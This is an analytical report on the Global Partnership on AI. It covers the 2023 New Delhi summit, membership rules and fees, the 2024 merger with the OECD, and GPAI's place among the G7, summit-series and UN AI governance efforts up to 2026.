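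HamsLive reported that he also announced an Indian proposal for a "GPAI Governance Summit" to finalise a common minimum framework for safe and trusted AI. None of these plans is in the declaration. The closest passage is paragraph 8, where ministers supported the joint development of "risk management frameworks and governance mechanisms" but did not assign that work to GPAI. In paragraph 3 they undertook to act "within our respective jurisdictions", through regulations and standards where appropriate, so lawmaking stayed with the members, as in GPAI's terms of reference.

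Chandrasekhar may have been describing an understanding that ministers reached at the summit but left out of the text. Barrot's remarks give him some support, since the French minister also said that members were ready for "an important role in shaping the governance of AI". But Barrot did not call that role central, and he did not mention guardrails or a framework. Chandrasekhar had also told Mint in November, before any ministers met, that the summit would build on the points for global regulation he had presented at Bletchley. His December announcement looks more like India's programme for its year as chair than a decision by 29 governments.

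His remarks about including the Global South and developing AI for agriculture matched the declaration more closely, as it covers both. He also mentioned applications in health care, which the declaration leaves out, although health was already one of GPAI's themes.

India Education Diary's *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023), an account that reads like a government press release, lists among the outcomes that India had brought "all major initiatives for AI" together at one event. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, did give a keynote speech, and Camrose took part in a public discussion. More than 22,000 people attended, most of them online. This made the summit a successful gathering and gave GPAI some of the public attention its leaders had wanted, but no authority over the UN's work or the safety summits.

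### Who could join

India could not make GPAI a world body without many more members. GPAI started with 15 members and had 25 by the time ministers met in Tokyo in November 2022. Eight of the ten newcomers were EU countries, and the others were Brazil and Israel. The ministers admitted Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye at that meeting, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's summary of the results, *GPAIサミット2022結果概要*. The total was still 29 after New Delhi. Only seven members were middle-income countries by the World Bank's classification, none was a low-income country, and Senegal was the only African member.

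A country applied with a letter of intent from a minister or an authorised ambassador endorsing the values of the OECD Principles. The Executive Council then assessed the country's commitment to those values, its record of advancing responsible AI at home and abroad, and the AI expertise in its region. The Steering Committee could comment. Ministers made the decision, which required a two-thirds majority if any member objected.

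These criteria favoured countries that already had an AI sector. Under GPAI's *Membership and Observers* (2021), applicants were to report five years of government spending on AI research and, where they had the figures, the number of AI patents and advanced degrees. The document also lists indices for checking their answers, including Freedom House's freedom score, two measures of democracy and rankings of national AI capacity.

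A poor country with few researchers would have struggled to make a strong case on this form, though GPAI had eased the test by 2023. Its 2022 terms required the Executive Council to consider regional differences when judging expertise, and to reach out to possible members in under-represented regions. The democracy scores were also only a guide, and GPAI admitted Türkiye in a year when Freedom House rated it "Not Free".

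The membership fee was another obstacle, since Senegal's normal share was the same as the United States'. Members also had to pay for their own officials' travel to meetings.

In paragraph 14 of the declaration, the ministers reaffirmed their commitment to a diverse membership, "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries". They did not say how many they hoped to admit or by when, and they offered no help with the fee. They also tied any expansion to "shared values". Barrot, too, wanted GPAI open to partners who shared its members' attachment to democracy. This limit fit poorly with the comparison to the WHO, which admits countries regardless of their system of government and includes China.

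Outlook India reported that members "elevated" Senegal to GPAI's Steering Committee at the New Delhi summit. Senegal presumably took the seat reserved for an emerging or developing country, which would have given an African government a say in drawing up the work plan. But in June 2024 GPAI listed the governments on the committee as India, Japan, Serbia, the United Kingdom and the United States, so either Senegal no longer held a seat or the list was incomplete.

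Two people in the audience at the October IGF session had asked how other countries could take part. One, a Peruvian who had just finished an internship at the OECD, said her country had passed a law on AI for social purposes and that its prime minister might be interested in GPAI. Paic told her that the 2023 intake had closed and that countries could apply again in 2024, with a deadline in June or July.

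The other spoke for the government of Slovakia, which was considering membership, and asked how non-members could participate in New Delhi. Singh said they were welcome at the side events, but the ministerial and Steering Committee meetings were for members only. Slovakia already belonged to the EU and the OECD, so there was little doubt about its values or its ability to pay. But under the normal timetable, ministers would not have considered its application until their next annual meeting in late 2024, months after the secretariat's extended hosting arrangement was due to end.

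## The merger with the OECD and what followed, 2024–2026

GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, and every OECD country became a member automatically, so Slovakia no longer had to apply. The merger terms also made Slovakia co-chair, with India, for the rest of that year. GPAI's officials had approved those terms only on 26 June, four days before the secretariat's hosting arrangement ran out.

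### How members chose the OECD

The small working group that came out of the 2023 summit began with 18 members and met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it put two options to the Executive Council. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Council chose the joint body at the same meeting.

The list did not include keeping the existing arrangement, in which the OECD only housed the staff. GPAI did not explain the omission in its concept note, but members had just spent a year failing to renew that arrangement. Moving out of the OECD would have best protected GPAI's independence, but it would have required finding a new host in less than four months, which made it hard for the members who cared most about independence to argue for it.

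The Council asked that the joint body keep GPAI's identity, include countries fairly, serve its members and give the experts and their support centres a place. Members then kept asking for changes to the draft. On 4 June the Executive Council approved it on condition that it include more about the support centres. One member, which GPAI did not name, later asked for clearer wording on equal treatment and control of the budget. Officials made their last changes on 26 June and gave ministers two days to comment, with silence counting as approval.

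Canada, France and Japan each paid for a support centre, and they stood to lose influence if OECD staff took over the experts' work. The wording on equal treatment addresses a different concern by giving members the same rights "irrespective of their OECD membership status", a guarantee that only the six countries outside the OECD needed. India may well have been the unnamed member, since it held the chair and wanted GPAI to lead the world on AI, but the other five also had an interest in equal treatment.

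India hosted a second summit on 3 July to announce the merger. In the summit's declaration (GPAI, 2024), ministers recalled their earlier promise to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". For the merged body, they promised equal participation, consensus and an active role for the support centres, but did not repeat the promise of independence.

### The new rules

Ministers meet in the Council, which gives general direction and endorses officials' decisions. Officials meet in the Plenary, where they approve the work programme, the budget, reports and new members. The Plenary works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Between Plenary meetings, a smaller Steering Group prepares proposals about once a month.

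| | Before the merger | Since the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Ministerial Council, once a year | Council, normally once a year |
| Officials | Executive Council, three times a year | Plenary, at least twice a year |
| Preparing the work plan | Steering Committee, where governments and experts had equal votes | Steering Group, with no power to decide |
| Experts | About 150 | More than 500 |
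| Writing official reports | Experts, with the centres' support | OECD secretariat, in consultation with experts |
| Admitting a country | Two-thirds majority if a member objected | Consensus |
| Yearly contribution | EUR 54,000 per member | EUR 20,000 for members that do not pay into the OECD's core budget |

GPAI's experts group and the OECD's network of AI experts became a single community. The co-chairs of its working groups attend the Plenary as observers, along with representatives of the three support centres, business, trade unions and civil society. They can argue with governments there, but experts no longer have the votes they held on the old Steering Committee.

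The change in who writes the reports probably matters more. The old terms kept the secretariat out of the substance of the experts' work. Now the secretariat drafts each official report, consults the experts, and publishes it with the GPAI and OECD logos once the Plenary approves it. An approved report has the backing of all the member governments, which should make it more useful to a ministry than one that came with a disclaimer.

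Experts who want to work outside the official programme can use a separate "affiliated" brand. They inform members through the secretariat, members have three weeks to comment, and the results are published under a different logo. The partnership's budget does not fund this work. The experts' 2023 proposal to make detection tools a condition for releasing AI models would probably have been published under this brand, since 44 countries and the EU seem unlikely to have all endorsed it.

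Members' equal rights also apply only within the partnership. It operates under the OECD's rules of procedure, and its budget is part of the overall OECD budget, which OECD countries adopt. India can therefore block a GPAI spending plan but has no vote on the larger budget that pays for it. OECD and non-OECD members have shared the chair more evenly, with one co-chair from each group every year: India and Slovakia in 2024, Serbia and Slovakia in 2025, and Singapore and South Korea in 2026.

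### Who pays now

Most of the secretariat's money now comes from the OECD's core budget, to which all 38 OECD countries contribute. The six original members outside the OECD each pay EUR 20,000 a year, or EUR 120,000 in total, compared with EUR 324,000 at the old rate. Two countries that joined in 2026 bring the total to EUR 160,000. That is a few percent of the US$5 million a year that Wyckoff considers the minimum for a new international body, so GPAI's financial stability depends on OECD countries' contributions.

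Governments can also support official projects through voluntary contributions to the OECD, without sending money to the centres in Montreal or Paris. The centres still depend on Canada, France and Japan, and affiliated projects must still find their own sponsors.

According to CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* for 2024–25, the UK government put more than £1.2 million into Weave, an open platform for electricity data that the Montreal centre developed with the Centre for AI and Climate. Wyckoff's remark that governments find it "nearly impossible" to fund each other's centres was therefore a little too strong, though CEIMIA does not specify which partner received the money.

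### What GPAI gained and gave up

Wyckoff, writing for Brookings, argued that the merger would give the experts a way to influence policy that they had lacked. The OECD's working party on AI governance now takes part in the same discussions, and it helps prepare the OECD's recommendations to governments. These recommendations are not legally binding, but countries use them. The G20, for example, based its AI principles on the OECD's. Experts frustrated by GPAI's lack of influence would have good reason to accept the OECD's rules in exchange for more of it.

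Experts can no longer publish under GPAI's full name without every government's consent. This seems a more serious loss than losing a separate secretariat, which was already in the OECD's building. Governments are least likely to agree on findings that embarrass one of them, and an outside expert is often the best person to report those. Experts can get around the problem by publishing under the affiliated brand, but readers may reasonably give such a report less weight.

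The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, was positive about the change. The chairman of its board, John Hepburn, called the transition a considerable challenge that the centre had met brilliantly. CEIMIA presented the division of work as a strength, with the OECD coordinating policy projects on which members agree and the three centres running more exploratory, applied projects under the affiliated brand. The centre depends on public grants and benefits from its link to GPAI, so it was unlikely to criticise the change in its annual report.

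GPAI has moved far from the applied role that the United States had wanted for it. The work that carries GPAI's full name is now mostly policy work, and many of the applied projects are outside the official programme and budget.

Those projects have continued, and CEIMIA has begun to report on who uses them. It counted 35 project outputs in 2024–25 and more than 60 organisations that had tested or adopted its results since 2021. The second figure combines testing and adoption, so it doesn't show how many organisations went beyond testing. Weave is a clearer success. It holds smart-meter data from over two million British homes, and people in more than 40 countries have downloaded data from it.

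### Who joined

The merger increased GPAI's membership from 28 countries to 44, and the EU remained a member. All 16 new countries belonged to the OECD. Thirteen were European, and the others were Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. The merger also brought the OECD's members together with six non-OECD countries, including India and Brazil, all of which were already in GPAI.

On the day of the announcement, Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024) reported plans to reach 65 countries by February and described GPAI as the future "global AI regulator". Ministers had put neither idea in the declaration. The article presented the expansion as a remedy for the dominance of EU countries, yet ten of the 16 new members belonged to the EU.

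OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* currently lists 46 countries and the EU as members. The two newest, Malta and Saudi Arabia, joined in February 2026. GPAI was supposed to have reached 65 members a year earlier.

In 2023, seven of GPAI's 28 member countries were middle-income by the World Bank's classification. The merger added two more, Colombia and Costa Rica, making nine of 44. Malta and Saudi Arabia, both high-income, brought the membership to 46, and the World Bank moved Costa Rica to the high-income group in 2025. By the 2025 classification, eight of the 46 members are middle-income, or 17%, down from 25% in 2023. In July 2024 ministers repeated their promise to focus on low- and middle-income countries, but GPAI still has no low-income member, and Senegal is still its only African member.

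Countries can now apply at any time, and the fee is less than half what it was. But admission requires consensus, so ministers can no longer outvote a member that objects to an applicant. Applicants must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, be able to nominate experts, and show that they promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights". The existing members evidently do not take the human rights condition to require democracy, since they admitted Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. France had wanted partners who shared its attachment to democracy.

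### Meetings and projects since the merger

The Plenary first met on 12–13 November 2024, and ministers gathered in Belgrade on 4 December. In its Belgrade declaration, GPAI (2024) confirmed that the merged body's official name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

Ministers committed GPAI to "evidence-based analysis and development of best practices" on subjects such as jobs, data protection, biotechnology and farming. Unlike in 2023, they did not mention applied projects.

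At the meeting, the larger group also failed to agree on a proposed reference to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed five months earlier, in July. In its record of the meeting, GPAI (2024) noted that the membership was "not fully aligned" on including the reference, and the final text left it out. GPAI did not name the countries that objected, so the objections may not have come from the new members.

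Ministers planned to meet next in Bratislava at the end of 2025, but the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists no declaration from there. The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. This time GPAI published a summary by the co-chairs, Singapore and South Korea, rather than a declaration negotiated by all members (GPAI, 2026).

The co-chairs said GPAI's main projects would track AI policies, collect live data on computing capacity and investment, study AI agents, and examine AI's effects on agriculture. GPAI would also develop a policy toolkit with countries and organisations outside its membership, which may help poorer countries sooner than an invitation to join. Two of the listed products, a policy database and a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, carry the OECD.AI name. The co-chairs reported the three centres' pilots and competitions separately.

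Officials have met regularly and held their fifth Plenary in June 2026. The centres have also continued their Innovation Workshop. The latest, in Brazil on 19–20 May 2026, drew 75 people from more than fifteen countries, according to CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). Attendance was slightly lower than in 2023, although GPAI's expert community had more than tripled since then.

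The participants in Brazil discussed AI literacy, control over data, international cooperation, and cultural and linguistic diversity in AI models. CEIMIA noted that these topics reflected Canadian priorities and said it intended to align its future work with Canada's national AI strategy. This alignment is natural for a centre with Canadian funding, but it will not reassure members who thought the founders had too much control.

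### The other forums in late 2026

Wyckoff had predicted that the merged GPAI would be "a critical node in the overall network" of AI governance. In August 2026 he co-wrote *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a review of that summer's AI diplomacy. It covered the G7, the UN, American initiatives and a new Chinese-led organisation that 29 countries had agreed to establish. It did not mention GPAI. The paper was mainly about summits, and GPAI held only a meeting of officials that summer, but GPAI had also done little that other governments needed to respond to.

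GPAI has its clearest role in the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD has built a reporting framework for the G7's voluntary code, through which companies publish answers about how they find and manage risks. GPAI's members have made improving the framework one of their projects. Companies and other organisations filed 25 reports in 2025, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The OECD released a simpler version of the framework in May 2026 and received 31 reports between June and September.

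Reporting remains voluntary, and the reports are the organisations' own accounts of what they do. They may require little extra work from European firms. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that the French AI safety centre CeSIA found that EU rules cover the subjects of 80% of the framework's questions, so companies can reuse much of the same evidence. But political interest has weakened. Tanner and colleagues noted that the G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts of their June 2026 summit.

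The summit series that began at Bletchley continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and its focus widened from safety to include economic benefits and access. At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration on sharing AI's benefits, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India thus found a much larger audience for its agenda than GPAI could offer. GPAI held its Council meeting at the summit and contributed to the Trusted AI Commons, one of the summit's planned results, through a call for open-source tools.

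The UN has moved furthest since 2023. It now has a scientific panel of 40 experts, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, which published its first report in July 2026. The panel assesses evidence but declines to recommend policies, arguing that this would politicise its work. It closely resembles the AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that Canada and France proposed in 2018.

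Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). That is more than three times GPAI's membership. GPAI's part in the UN's work is indirect. The OECD sent the organisers written advice beforehand in its own name (OECD, 2026), and several GPAI members took part as governments.

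The Dialogue's future is less certain than its attendance suggests. The scientific panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue. It will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). The co-chairs will be the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea. South Korea also co-chaired GPAI's Council in February 2026.
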